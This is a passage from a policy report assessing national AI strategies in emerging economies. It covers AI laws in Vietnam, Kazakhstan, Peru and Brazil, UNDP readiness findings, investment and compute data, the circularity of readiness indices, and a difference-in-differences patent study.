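Companies had to adjust to two sets of rules in quick succession. In June 2025 the Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry with Vietnam's first provisions on AI systems, which were due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The AI law replaced that whole framework on 1 March (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Investors who wanted predictable rules would have found the second law more detailed than the first, but might have wondered how long it would last.

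Viet Nam's AI law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk, according to a translation on the government's news portal (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Suppliers must classify a system before putting it into use, and notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's lives, health or rights, also need an assessment of whether they meet the law's requirements. Most suppliers and users of existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance. It is therefore too early to judge how well the government enforces the law.

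Vietnam's AI law could attract some foreign investors and deter others. It offers AI companies the highest incentives available under the country's investment and technology laws. But foreign suppliers of high-risk systems need a legal contact in Vietnam, and important applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure. That infrastructure can include privately built data centres, so the rule may favour companies that build in Vietnam over those that serve it from abroad.

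The law requires the Prime Minister to issue a national AI strategy, rather than the strategy leading to the law as might be expected. The Prime Minister must review the strategy at least every three years, and it must include indicators of progress. Ministries and local governments must include its tasks in their own plans and find the resources for them. Most national AI strategies have no such legal backing.

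In September 2025 the ministry promised to deliver both the law and a new strategy by the end of the year, according to *Vietnam's AI Push* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The law met that deadline, but about 18 months after Resolution 57, the People's Army Newspaper reported that Vietnam was still developing the strategy. This may be why Faveri and Bhasin list Vietnam as preparing a strategy, even though it issued one in 2021.

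The newspaper also reported that Vietnam was still considering whether to set up a national AI development fund, although the law already provided for one. The government had approved an implementation plan with tasks, deadlines and responsible bodies two days after the law took effect, according to VietnamPlus. The law seems to have prompted administrative planning quickly, but passing a law doesn't guarantee funding any more than adopting a strategy does.

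### Kazakhstan, Peru and Brazil

Kazakhstan passed an AI law while, by Faveri and Bhasin's count, it was still preparing its first strategy. Parliament adopted the law on 29 October 2025 and the president signed it on 17 November (Wolters Kluwer, *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*). It took effect on 18 January 2026 (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026, *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*). In July 2024, the government had approved a "concept" for developing AI, which could count as a strategy under a looser definition. It is unclear whether the concept led to the law.

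Before this law, Kazakhstan's only legislation on AI was a general information technology law that mentioned "intelligent robots". The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts Central Asia's First AI Law* reports that, under the new law, people should be told when AI has influenced a decision about them and may ask for an explanation. The law also provides for a national platform where developers can build and test AI systems for a limited period, according to Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*.

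Kazakhstan's AI ministry said the law "creates conditions for attracting international investment", in a statement that de Leon quotes. The ministry is judging its own law, which has been in force for less than a year. A clear law could reassure investors for the same reasons as a clear strategy, and more strongly, because a new government can't drop a law as easily. But companies also have to spend money to comply with labelling rules and duties to explain decisions.

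Peru legislated much earlier, in July 2023. Members of Congress initiated its Law 31814, although the executive branch had drafted a strategy in 2021. The law declares promoting AI to be in the national interest. It also lists principles and names the government's digital secretariat as the responsible authority, two steps that governments usually take one after the other.

Peru passed its AI law early, but the government did not issue the regulation setting out prohibited and high-risk uses until September 2025, more than two years later. A comparison by date of first AI law would therefore put Peru more than two years ahead of Vietnam, even though the two countries adopted their first detailed rules for risky systems only a few months apart.

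Brazil's legislators also started before the government published its strategy in April 2021, introducing AI bills in 2019 and 2020. In 2022 the Senate asked a commission of legal experts to draft a replacement for the existing bills. The Senate's president introduced the result as Bill 2338 in May 2023, and the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025. If the Chamber changes the bill, the changes must go back to the Senate. The Senate's version would ban some uses of AI, regulate high-risk ones and have the data protection authority coordinate the other regulators. Brazil fits the usual sequence in that respect, since an existing data protection authority would become the centre of AI regulation.

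None of these four countries is an example of a strategy leading directly to a law. Party leaders drove the process in Vietnam, and legislators drove it in Peru and Brazil. Strategies may still have made it easier to write laws, by giving officials a shared vocabulary or some practice in working together. But counting every AI law passed after a strategy as a result of that strategy would overstate the effect of strategies.

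Legislation isn't always a sign of progress, either. The OECD's case study of AI governance in Africa advises governments to review their data protection, consumer and sector laws before drafting a new one. Where regulators have little capacity, it suggests that enforcing existing laws better may be more effective than creating new institutions. By this standard, a country with an active data protection office and no AI law could be ahead of one that doesn't enforce its AI law.

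### Zimbabwe's charter

The link between strategy and later steps is much clearer in Zimbabwe, though the country unusually adopted its main statement of principles after its strategy. The president launched the strategy on 13 March 2026, according to Business Times' *Strategy without statute*. The cabinet approved the statement of principles, the National AI Charter, in November 2026, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe Cabinet Approves National Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2026). The charter is meant to guide how officials carry out the strategy.

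The charter took longer than planned. Earlier in 2026, the minister for information technology had said that it was final and would launch within two weeks (Chuma, *National AI Charter set for rollout as Government accelerates digital transformation*).

Zimbabwe's AI charter contains ethical rules, oversight mechanisms and a complaints process, according to Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*. By including a complaints process, it goes further than most ethics charters. The information minister described its commitments as binding. A cabinet decision can bind ministries, but Zimbabwe has no AI statute, and without one it is hard to see how a court could enforce the charter against a private company.

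The country has a data protection law that applies to companies, but African Law Matters reports few publicly visible enforcement actions in the roughly four years it has been in force. A complaints process for AI could have the same problem, because someone has to investigate the complaints.

Zimbabwe's government has at least assigned some of the work. On 4 December 2026, *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that all ministries and agencies must name an AI liaison officer and write their own implementation plans. An outside reviewer could check in a year how many officers are in post and how many plans exist.

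### When AI arrives before the rules

According to reviews of what happens inside governments, AI adoption is less orderly than the sequence assumed in strategies and laws, in which a government decides how it will use AI and then starts to use it.

The broadest such review is *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). It draws on 26 national assessments completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. Each assessment combines desk research, interviews and workshops where local participants check the findings. UNDP looked for patterns that recurred across countries, but did not rank them or add up scores.

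It mainly argues that people should stop thinking of readiness as something a country achieves before it adopts AI. Governments already use AI that came with a software platform, a supplier's product or a development programme. An assessment is then more useful for finding problems, such as dependence on one supplier or an office that lacks the skills to question what it has bought.

UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend*, a summary of its work on AI, says that in many places AI enters institutions through purchases, suppliers' tools and everyday use before the systems to govern it are fully in place. For instance, a ministry might renew its office software and find that the new version includes an AI assistant. A strategy that requires approval for "AI projects" would probably not cover it, because nobody in the ministry decided to adopt AI.

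A companion study, UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from workshops and visits in eleven countries and territories. It finds that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates, and that civil servants make some informally, without guidance or an approval process.

This suggests testing a strategy by whether it changes what procurement officers do. For example, it could require them to ask suppliers which products contain AI, where the data go and how the government can leave the contract. UNDP reports that procurement emerged as a practical way to steer AI in Trinidad and Tobago. Rwanda has had a national AI policy since 2023, but UNDP's work there showed a need for clearer coordination on AI risks, so the policy, though detailed, had not settled who should respond when something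 goes wrong.

UNDP says the countries in its review are not a representative sample. It carried out the assessments in response to governments' requests and its own priorities, and governments that ask for help may be more worried about AI than others, or better organised. The review therefore supports the claim that AI is often in use before there are rules for it, but it can't show in what share of countries this happens.

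UNDP also advises the governments it assesses. It helped shape the AI strategies of Mauritius, Zimbabwe and Ghana, and its AI programme supports more than 60 projects in over 40 countries. In webinar slides, UNDP described its assessments as an "entry point for deeper work and implementation support". Because it offers training and advice, UNDP has a reason to find that governments need them. It also has a reason to soften its criticism of partner governments, especially when the government co-wrote the assessment, as with UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment of Mongolia* (2025).

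Neither incentive obviously explains the finding about purchases and everyday use, and a World Bank survey supports it. *How are governments using AI?* covers 60 economies and finds that government use of AI is often informal and limited to individual tasks. Access to the tools is growing faster than formal guidance, and the Bank warns about "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's approval. The Bank advises governments too, but it collected its evidence separately.

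### What African officials say is holding them back

The OECD's case study covers how governments carry out a strategy once they have one. Its evidence comes mainly from the officials who attended the Nairobi workshop, so it is closer to self-reporting than to an independent audit. These officials know their own obstacles well, but they may be more willing to mention a lack of money than a badly run project.

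Reviews of implementation described several problems that publishing a strategy does not solve. Clear mandates, coordination between ministries and ways to monitor progress were still emerging in most countries. Many countries have a data protection authority and a telecoms regulator, but these bodies have little technical ability to assess AI-specific risks. Aid budgets are falling, and AI has to compete with spending that produces results sooner.

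Governments often lack stable funding for AI systems after a pilot project ends, when the systems still need monitoring, maintenance and sometimes retraining on new data. If a government's strategy counts pilots as successes, it could therefore report a growing number of projects while the older ones stop working.

Some governments have nevertheless delivered what they promised. Egypt's strategy called for a national foundation model, and the OECD reports that Egypt has developed an Arabic one, Karnak, which public offices have used to process documents. By contrast, Senegal's start-up policy includes a regulatory sandbox (a scheme for testing products under a regulator's supervision), but the sandbox was not yet operating.

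### Counting completed actions

An official progress report or audit can go further than a workshop by checking each promised action against the record, but only if the strategy is specific enough to check. Chile's strategy can be checked this way because its actions have dates. Nigeria's two-year report lists achievements, but there are no targets to compare them with. Vietnam's next strategy should be easier to audit than its first, because the law now requires indicators.

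Even a good count of completed actions usually gives every action the same weight, so publishing a guide counts as much as opening a computing centre. Officials who want a high completion rate can also fill the plan with easy actions or work that is nearly finished. An auditor could reduce both problems by reporting how much was spent on each action and when work on it began.

Each action's start date matters most for judging the strategy itself. In a hypothetical case, a government lists 100 actions and completes 60 within three years. If ministries had already budgeted for 45 of those 60 before anyone drafted the strategy, it could have prompted at most 15. The official completion rate would be 60 percent regardless of how many the strategy prompted.

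Nigeria's language model, for example, might well exist without the country's AI strategy. The OECD describes the model, Atlas, as covering Nigeria's three main languages and Nigerian-accented English. The communications minister announced a multilingual model in April 2024, four months before the government published its draft strategy. The model and the strategy both came from a ministry that was already interested in AI.

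Countries without a strategy offer a rough comparison. Ecuador has none, by Faveri and Bhasin's count, but it has worked with UNDP on a roadmap for a regulatory sandbox. Malawi and Guatemala have none either, and both have gone through a UNDP assessment. If many such countries take the same steps as countries with strategies, at about the same pace, then a long list of completed actions is weak evidence that strategies have an effect. To find out, a reviewer would have to record the same steps, with dates, in both groups, including steps that nobody had promised.

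## Cross-country comparisons: readiness scores, investment flows and use of AI

If national AI strategies work, countries that have one should attract more investment or use AI more widely than similar countries without one. Countries with strategies do tend to receive more investment, but they also tend to be larger and richer, which may explain the whole difference.

### Where the money goes

Foreign direct investment (FDI) rose by 6 percent in 2025 to $1.6 trillion, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). Some of this money only passed through European financial centres, and without it the rise was 4 percent. UNCTAD revises these figures as better data come in, and in January 2026 it had put the increase at 14 percent.

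The table combines UNCTAD's figures with data from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) on colocation centres, which are data centres that rent space to many customers.

| Income group | FDI in 2024 | FDI in 2025 | Change | Share of colocation capacity, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $1,029 billion | $1,119 billion | +9% | 77% |
| Upper-middle | $337 billion | $345 billion | +2% | 18% |
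| Lower-middle | $147 billion | $140 billion | −5% | 5% |
| Low | $18 billion | $20 billion | +10% | Under 0.1% |

High-income economies account for nearly all of the increase. Investment in developing economies is also concentrated, with about three-quarters of their FDI going to ten countries, according to UNCTAD's *AI investment boom risks widening global development divide*.

Investment in AI is growing much faster than investment overall. UNCTAD tracks greenfield projects, in which a foreign company builds something new instead of buying an existing business. The value of announced projects in AI infrastructure and related technologies rose from less than $50 billion in 2020 to almost $350 billion in 2025. Over those six years, the European Union attracted about 30 percent of the announced investment, the United States 9 percent and India 8 percent.

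India's share is large for a lower-middle-income country, so group totals make the other countries appear to attract more investment than they do. UNCTAD reports that low- and lower-middle-income countries together attracted 15 percent of investment in critical minerals and a smaller share of investment in AI. India must therefore have received more than half of the group's AI investment.

In 2025 an Emirati fund announced a $43 billion AI campus in France, more than twice the foreign direct investment that all low-income countries together received that year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the French figure is a plan and the other is money actually invested. Companies carry out such projects over several years, and they delay, shrink or cancel some of them. UNCTAD's AI category also includes some related technologies, such as cybersecurity and blockchain.

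UNCTAD says that, besides familiar conditions such as reliable power and a large market, AI investors need water and access to advanced chips, which a government cannot provide just by publishing a strategy.

Total FDI is a poor measure of a strategy's effect because one deal can dominate it. Egypt was among the world's top 20 recipients in 2024 because of Ras El-Hekma, a huge construction and real estate project, and dropped out of the list in 2025. A comparison of Egypt's total FDI before and after its second AI strategy, published in 2025, would show a steep fall that had nothing to do with AI.

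### Do countries with a strategy receive more?

Six emerging economies were among the top 20 recipients of FDI in 2025: China, Brazil, Mexico, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. By Faveri and Bhasin's count, all except Vietnam have an AI strategy, compared with a third of all low- and middle-income countries.

This is weak evidence for strategies, because the large recipients are no more likely to have one than other countries of their size. All six are among the 15 most populous emerging economies, and 13 of those 15 have a strategy. Six countries picked at random from the 15 would include an average of 5.2 with a strategy. Among the large recipients the number is five, or six if Vietnam's 2021 document counts.

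Comparing average investment in countries with and without a strategy can mislead, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 20 large emerging economies each attract $1 billion of AI investment, and 110 small ones each attract $50 million. Suppose also that 18 of the large ones and 26 of the small ones have a strategy, and that strategies have no effect. Countries with a strategy would still receive an average of $439 million, compared with $72 million for the others.

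Dividing investment by population or GDP would reduce this problem but not remove it. Investors may need a minimum number of customers before they build anything, so a large market can attract more investment per person as well as more in total.

### Computing power and sovereign AI projects

Counts of state-backed AI clusters reflect government action more directly, since a ministry can decide to buy one. Stanford HAI's counts use data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large clusters of AI chips. By 2025, South Asia had two state-backed clusters, the Middle East and North Africa three, and Latin America and the Caribbean eight. East Asia and the Pacific had 27, excluding China, North America had 41, and Europe and Central Asia had 44.

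The number of clusters in a region does not closely follow the share of its countries that have adopted a strategy. Five of the eight South Asian countries have a strategy, compared with fewer than a third of those in Latin America and the Caribbean, yet South Asia has fewer clusters. Europe's growth from three clusters in 2018 owes much to a programme in which European governments buy supercomputers together. Small countries elsewhere could learn more from that programme than from Europe's strategy documents.

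Stanford HAI's count covers only very large systems and leaves out systems that governments have planned but not built. It also excludes private clusters, which provide most of the world's large-scale AI computing power and which public bodies can often rent. A country may therefore have adequate computing power without a state-backed cluster.

A second count, by the Washington research institute CNAS, includes much smaller projects. It covers "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments pay for domestic computing power, models or data to reduce their dependence on foreign AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 such projects in 67 countries as of mid-2026, excluding the United States and China. India had the most, with 11, and 40 percent of the countries had only one.

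The 184 projects in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) include some that are only announced, in procurement or in development, as well as those that are operational. A project is labelled operational even if only some of its services are available. To qualify for the index, a project needs a formal government commitment and a government contribution of something of value, such as money, land or a tax credit. Where the government has published a budget, its contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

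Investment is far more concentrated than the projects are. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the ten biggest spenders account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Disclosed totals elsewhere rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. These figures overstate actual spending because they include budgets and announced plans.

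Governments can start such projects without an AI strategy. Ten countries entered the index for the first time in the first half of 2026. By Faveri and Bhasin's count, at least three of them (Cambodia, Papua New Guinea and Paraguay) had no strategy at the end of 2025. Kazakhstan has a national language model but was still preparing its strategy at the end of 2025.

Even if countries with strategies had more projects, part of the difference could come from how CNAS collects data. CNAS counts a project's mention in a strategy as the formal commitment, and its researchers review the index when a government announces a new strategy. They are therefore more likely to notice a project and find documents for it if the country has a strategy.

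### Indices that give points for a strategy

Researchers who lack good data on investment or use may turn to a readiness index, which ranks countries by how prepared they are to use or govern AI. Some of these indices give points for having a strategy, which makes them unsuitable for testing whether strategies work.

Suppose a strategy counts for 10 percent of a readiness index, and a country scores 50 out of 100 on everything else. Its total is 0.9 × 50 = 45 without a strategy and 55 once it publishes one, even if nothing else changes. The ten-point gain comes entirely from the scoring rule, so it isn't evidence that strategies raise readiness.

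Several current indices have this problem to some degree. The table includes the AI Investment Potential Index, which *AIIPI 2026* (Taieb, Zanuso and colleagues, 2026) describes for the French development agency, AFD.

| Index | Countries | Does having a strategy raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | 195 | Yes, under policy capacity |
| AI Investment Potential Index (AFD) | 193 | Yes, with a weight of 2.26% |
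| Global Index on Responsible AI | Up to 138 | Probably, since it tracks government commitments |
| AI Preparedness Index (International Monetary Fund) | 174 | Apparently not directly; it uses measures such as internet access, science education and adaptable laws |

Even a small weight for having a strategy can change how a country near a boundary is classified. AFD's index sorts countries into four stages, and the third, "advanced potential", starts at 51 points. If the index is a simple weighted sum, a country that scores 50 on everything else would have 48.9 points without a strategy and 51.1 with one, so publishing a strategy would move it from "consolidating" to "advanced" potential.

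Circularity is less of a problem for rankings in a single year. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared seven indices and found a correlation of 0.93 between Oxford Insights' index and the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's), where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If only the first gives points for a strategy, those points can't change the overall order much. They matter more in a study of change over time, because power grids and universities improve slowly, while a new strategy can add its points all at once.

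Other pairs of indices agree much less. The average correlation among all seven was only 0.33, so researchers could get different results depending on which one they chose. The indices differ partly because they measure different things, such as research output, public administration or the protection of rights.

Levy Yeyati also warns that governments "invest for the index" and spend on whatever raises their rank. As anecdotal evidence, the paper mentions Latin American countries that published strategies, often in English, to be more visible in the rankings, even though they had hardly any money to carry them out. These anecdotes support the idea that rankings encourage governments to adopt strategies, but they cannot show how often this happens.

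Richer countries tend to score higher. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, doubling a country's income per head is associated with a rise of just under five points in both Oxford Insights' index and the IMF's. Income and whether a country is in Latin America together account for about 40 percent of the variation in each index. The exact figures are uncertain because the data may count some countries more than once. The notes to a related chart list 306 countries outside Latin America, which is more than exist.

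### Countries that score better than expected

A fairer way to use an index is to compare each country's score with the score one would expect it to have. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank working paper, does this with the IMF's scores for 2023. Its main benchmark is economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are, although people sometimes describe the result as a list of countries that outperform their income.

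Mandon fitted a straight line through the data, giving populous countries more weight:

predicted preparedness = *a* + *b* × economic complexity.

A country counts as an overperformer if its score lies above the line and exceeds a minimum for its income group. On the index's scale from 0 to 1, the minimum is 0.7 for high-income countries, 0.5 for upper-middle-income countries and 0.4 for the rest. The minimum excludes countries that do better than predicted but are still badly prepared.

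Twenty-four countries and territories passed. Ten are rich, including Singapore, Japan and Denmark. Of the 14 emerging economies, Albania, China, Costa Rica, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Ukraine are upper-middle-income; Ghana, India, Morocco, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Vietnam are lower-middle-income; and Rwanda is low-income. The list stays the same if every country has equal weight, so it does not depend on China's and India's large populations.

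In *AI readiness is a policy choice*, a World Bank blog post about the study, Mandon describes scores above the line as "the fingerprints of deliberate policy choices". The method cannot support a claim that strong, because the distance from the line reflects everything that affects preparedness apart from complexity, including income, geography and errors in the data.

Kazakhstan, for example, exports mostly oil, gas and minerals. These give it a low complexity score, but the revenue can pay for internet connections and schools, so it could well have scored above the line without any AI policy.

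Having a strategy does not explain the list well either. At least five of the 14 emerging economies got their 2023 scores without a finished strategy. Kazakhstan and Morocco were still preparing theirs at the end of 2025, Ghana and Sri Lanka formalised theirs in 2024, and Stanford HAI counts Costa Rica's among the new strategies of 2024 and 2025. Brazil, which published a strategy in 2021, scored lower than its complexity would predict.

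Mandon advises governments to start with regulation, which the blog post calls the top driver of overperformance in every income group. The working paper's figures, which divide the overperformers' scores among the four pillars of the IMF's index, are less uniform.

| Pillar | Low- and lower-middle-income | Upper-middle-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and ethics | 30.1% | 24.5% | 27.9% |
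| Skills and labour market | 25.3% | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 22.6% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| Digital infrastructure | 22.0% | 28.8% | 24.7% |

In the upper-middle-income group, infrastructure contributes the largest share of the score. These shares are weak evidence about causes, because the four pillars have equal weight and a country with equal marks on all of them would get 25 percent of its score from each. Regulation's 30.1 percent share among poorer overperformers therefore means that they score somewhat better on regulation than on the other pillars. Countries that did not make the list might have the same pattern.

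Mandon also reports that overperformers do better than other countries on regulation after allowing for complexity. But one would expect this from countries chosen for their high total scores, since regulation is part of the total.

History plays a larger role in another part of the paper, where Mandon used software to test a vast number of combinations of 67 historical, political and economic indicators and find which indicators consistently predicted the 2023 scores. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the most reliable positive predictors, while countries with frequent revolutions and coups scored lower. If conditions in 1960 still predict how ready a country is for AI, a few years of AI policy can probably change its position only slightly.

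The list is still useful for choosing which countries to study. Ghana and Rwanda both have data protection laws and dedicated offices for responsible AI, both of which cost far less than a supercomputer. Officials in a similar country could study what those offices do and whether companies have noticed any effect.

### Regressions of AI investment

No published regression appears to isolate the effect of a national AI strategy on AI investment in emerging economies. AFD's index comes closest, because Taieb and colleagues weighted its 18 indicators using a statistical analysis of which ones explain the AI investment countries receive. The weights are therefore a rough guide to how much a strategy helps predict investment when much else about the country is already known.

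| Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of AI research articles | 30.69% |
| Government effectiveness | 11.07% |
| Data privacy and protection | 6.80% |
| Connectivity | 6.40% |
| Population | 5.98% |
| GDP per person | 4.85% |
| AI strategy | 2.26% |

A strategy has about a fifth of the weight of government effectiveness and less than a tenth of the weight of research. This fits the view that investors care more about what a country can do than about what its government has published. The weights are shares of a score, not amounts of money, so a strategy's weight of 2.26 percent does not mean that it raises investment by 2.26 percent.

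The analysis controls for several relevant factors, including income, population, connectivity and the quality of government. But none of the 18 indicators measures electricity supply or earlier AI investment, and both probably matter a great deal for data centres. Rich countries and China receive most AI investment, so the weights may reflect what attracts investors to those countries better than what would attract them to Zambia.

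Controls can also hide part of a real effect. A strategy might lead a government to fund universities, whose researchers then publish more articles, and this research attracts investors. If a model controls for the number of articles, that effect is counted under research instead of the strategy, so the strategy's small weight could be too low. Investment can also produce research. When a foreign company opens a laboratory, its staff publish papers, which makes research look more like a cause of investment than it is.

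Taieb and colleagues nevertheless advise countries in the two lowest stages to prioritize AI strategies, along with digital infrastructure and data protection. To reach this advice, they compared each stage's average on every indicator with the next stage's and looked for the largest gaps. Even if countries in the higher stages have strategies more often, that is weak evidence that adopting one would attract investors. A strategy adds points to the score that decides a country's stage, and richer countries are more likely to have one anyway.

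### Who uses AI

Use of AI is a better measure of success than readiness scores, which can reward governments for what they have on paper. According to the World Bank, more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. The middle-income share was half soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so it seems to have slipped as use in rich countries grew.

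The four leaders all have very large populations. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people and high-income countries only 17 percent, so traffic per person was about six times as high in high-income countries. Without China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, it was about five times as high. ChatGPT traffic also doesn't capture the use of other chatbots or of AI features in other software, and people in China mostly use local products.

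Connectivity explains only part of the remaining gap. The World Bank's estimates for April 2025 give ChatGPT users as a share of internet users, so they already exclude people who are offline. Multiplying them by the share of people online gives a rough estimate for the whole population.

| Income group | People who use the internet | Internet users who use ChatGPT | Implied share of all people |
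|---|---|---|---|
| High | 93% | About 24% | About 22% |
| Lower-middle | 54% | 4.7% | About 2.5% |
| Low | 27% | 0.7% | About 0.2% |

People in high-income countries were nearly nine times as likely to use ChatGPT as people in lower-middle-income ones. Differences in internet access account for a factor of 1.7, and differences in use among people already online account for a factor of five.

Liu and Wang, in a 2024 study that Mandon cites, found that generative AI use is higher in countries with higher incomes, better digital infrastructure and more skilled workers. It is also higher where more people speak English well and where companies export digital services. Basic skills alone could explain a lot of the difference between countries. According to the World Bank, fewer than 5 percent of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 66 percent in high-income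 ones.

An AI strategy could raise use by improving some of these conditions, but one focused on internet access would not be enough. If lower-middle-income countries brought 93 percent of their people online and the share of their internet users who use ChatGPT stayed at its April 2025 level, only about 4.4 percent of their population would use it, a fifth of the rate in rich countries. The gain might be even smaller, because people who are offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online.

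## Before-and-after comparisons of countries that adopted AI policies

Countries that adopt AI policies tend to be larger and richer than those that don't, and researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing changes over time instead of levels. The largest study to do so covers many kinds of AI policy and measures patents, mostly in rich countries. In that study, patenting changed after governments introduced funding and infrastructure, but hardly at all after they introduced the kind of policy that includes national strategies.

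### How the comparison works

Suppose inventors in countries that adopted an AI policy filed an average of 1.00 AI patents a year beforehand and 1.20 afterwards, while inventors in other countries went from 1.00 to 1.32. The difference-in-differences estimate is 1.20/1.32 − 1, or about minus 9 percent, even though patenting rose in both groups. (These figures are invented to match the main result below.)

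The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy, the adopters' patenting would also have grown by 32 percent. Researchers can only check whether the two groups' patenting grew at the same rate before the policy. Even if it did, a recession or a change in patent law might have affected the adopters in the same year as the policy.

Countries also adopt policies in different years, which can distort a simple regression. Suppose country A adopts a policy at the start of 2012 and country B at the start of 2017, and each policy raises patenting by five percentage points a year from then on. Between 2016 and 2018, both countries gain ten points. A regression that compares B with A over that period would therefore show no effect, even though both policies raised patenting.

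A stacked design avoids this. For each adoption year, the researcher builds a dataset of the countries that adopted a policy that year and, for comparison, only countries that had not yet adopted one or never did. The researcher then stacks these datasets and estimates one average effect.

### What happened to AI inventors

In *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues used a stacked design to study AI inventors in 42 countries. They identified about 1.57 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019, using software trained on patents that the US patent office had labelled. They stopped at 2019 so that every patent had at least five years to be cited by later patents.

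For the policies, they started with more than 1,000 entries in the OECD's database. They put each description to a language model ten times and kept those that it classed as national and AI-related at least seven times. A country counts as an adopter from the year of its first such policy. In simplified form, their main equation is

log(expected patents) = *β* × policy + inventor + year,

where "policy" changes from 0 to 1 when the inventor's country adopts its first policy. The inventor term is a constant for each person, which removes the effect of ability and anything else about the person that doesn't change. The year term removes whatever affected all countries in that year.

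| Outcome | Change relative to countries without a policy | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patents that were novel | +2.8 percentage points | 2.49 |
| Number of novel patents | +3.4% | 2.07 |
| Number of AI patents | −9% | −2.58 |
| Average citations per patent | −30% | −1.73 |
| Patents weighted by citations | −37.5% | −1.93 |

The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be above about 2 or below about -2. The t-statistics for the citation results fall just short of that.

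A patent counts as novel if nobody filed one with similar text in the same year. Novel patents were about 50 percent more likely than average to reach the top 1 percent by citations, but also slightly more likely to receive no citations.

Liu and colleagues interpret the results as a J-curve, in which output dips before it rises. They suggest that governments encourage inventors to take on ambitious projects, many of which fail, and that the successes come later. Patenting began to recover after about three years. By the eighth year, inventors in adopting countries were still producing fewer patents overall than the comparison group, but significantly more breakthrough patents (the top 1 percent).

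American data give some direct support for part of this account. AI patents that acknowledge a government grant were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than other American AI patents, but about half as likely to be breakthroughs. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the government funds risky work that companies would avoid.

### How well the results hold up

Inventors in adopting countries were not falling behind before the policies, so the parallel-trends check supports the study. Liu and colleagues also assigned random adoption years to countries up to 1,000 times, and only about 3 percent of these random assignments produced a comparable fall in patenting. Leaving out the United States and China made little difference to the results.

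A test on patents unrelated to AI is more worrying. AI policy should affect these much less than AI patents, but the coefficients for the number of patents are nearly the same, at −0.097 for non-AI patents and −0.095 for AI patents. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that non-AI patents were affected much less. The non-AI estimate is not statistically significant because it is less precise, which does not show that the effect is zero. They suggest that a slowdown in AI could spill over into other fields, but it is hard to see why the spillover would be as large as the original effect. A more natural explanation is that something else slowed patenting in general in the adopting countries.

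The fall in patenting also depends on the method. When Liu and colleagues used another standard technique for policies adopted at different times, the estimated effect on the number of patents was zero to three decimal places, but the fall in citations remained. Controlling for income per head reduced the fall in citation-weighted patents from 37.5 to 18 percent. The rise in novelty held in most checks, although the other technique reduced it to one percentage point, with a t-statistic of 1.64.

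The shift towards novelty is too small to explain the drop in output directly. Novel patents took at most 13 percent longer to develop than others, so raising their share by 2.8 percentage points would reduce the number of patents by less than half a percent. Novel patents also received slightly more citations on average, so more of them should have raised average citations. Liu and colleagues could argue that many ambitious projects fail before anyone files a patent, which would explain why there were fewer patents but not why other inventors cited the remaining ones less.

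The evidence for a recovery by year eight is weak. The data end in 2019, so only a country that adopted its first policy in 2011 can have an eighth year, and the United States is the only such country in the paper's country-by-country results. Most of the other countries had a policy by 2019, so few were left for comparison. Judging by the paper's tables, these were mainly Taiwan, Poland, Malaysia, Hong Kong, Ukraine, Greece and Bulgaria, and Taiwan accounted for 86 percent of their AI patents. The result therefore seems to be largely a comparison of American inventors with Taiwanese ones. American inventors may well have produced more breakthroughs for reasons unrelated to a robotics programme launched in 2011.

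### Strategies, funding and rules

Liu and colleagues ran a separate analysis for each of the OECD's four policy categories, and these results are the most directly relevant to national AI strategies. An earlier draft, *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, lists what each category contains. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published t-statistics.

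| Type of policy | Examples | Novel share, percentage points | Number of AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | National strategies, coordinating bodies, public consultations, AI in government | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.5) | −2% (−4% to +1%) |
| Financial support | Research grants, loans, fellowships | +2.4 (+0.5 to +4.3) | −9% (−15% to −3%) |
| Enablers | Computing infrastructure, data sharing, skills | +3.6 (+0.9 to +6.3) | −14% (−22% to −6%) |
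| Guidance and regulation | Standards, ethics bodies, AI rules | −2.3 (−4.2 to −0.3) | −8% (−11% to −5%) |

Funding and infrastructure policies produced the study's overall pattern of more novelty and fewer patents. Guidance and regulation were associated with declines in both. Governance policies had no detectable effect on novelty, patents or citations.
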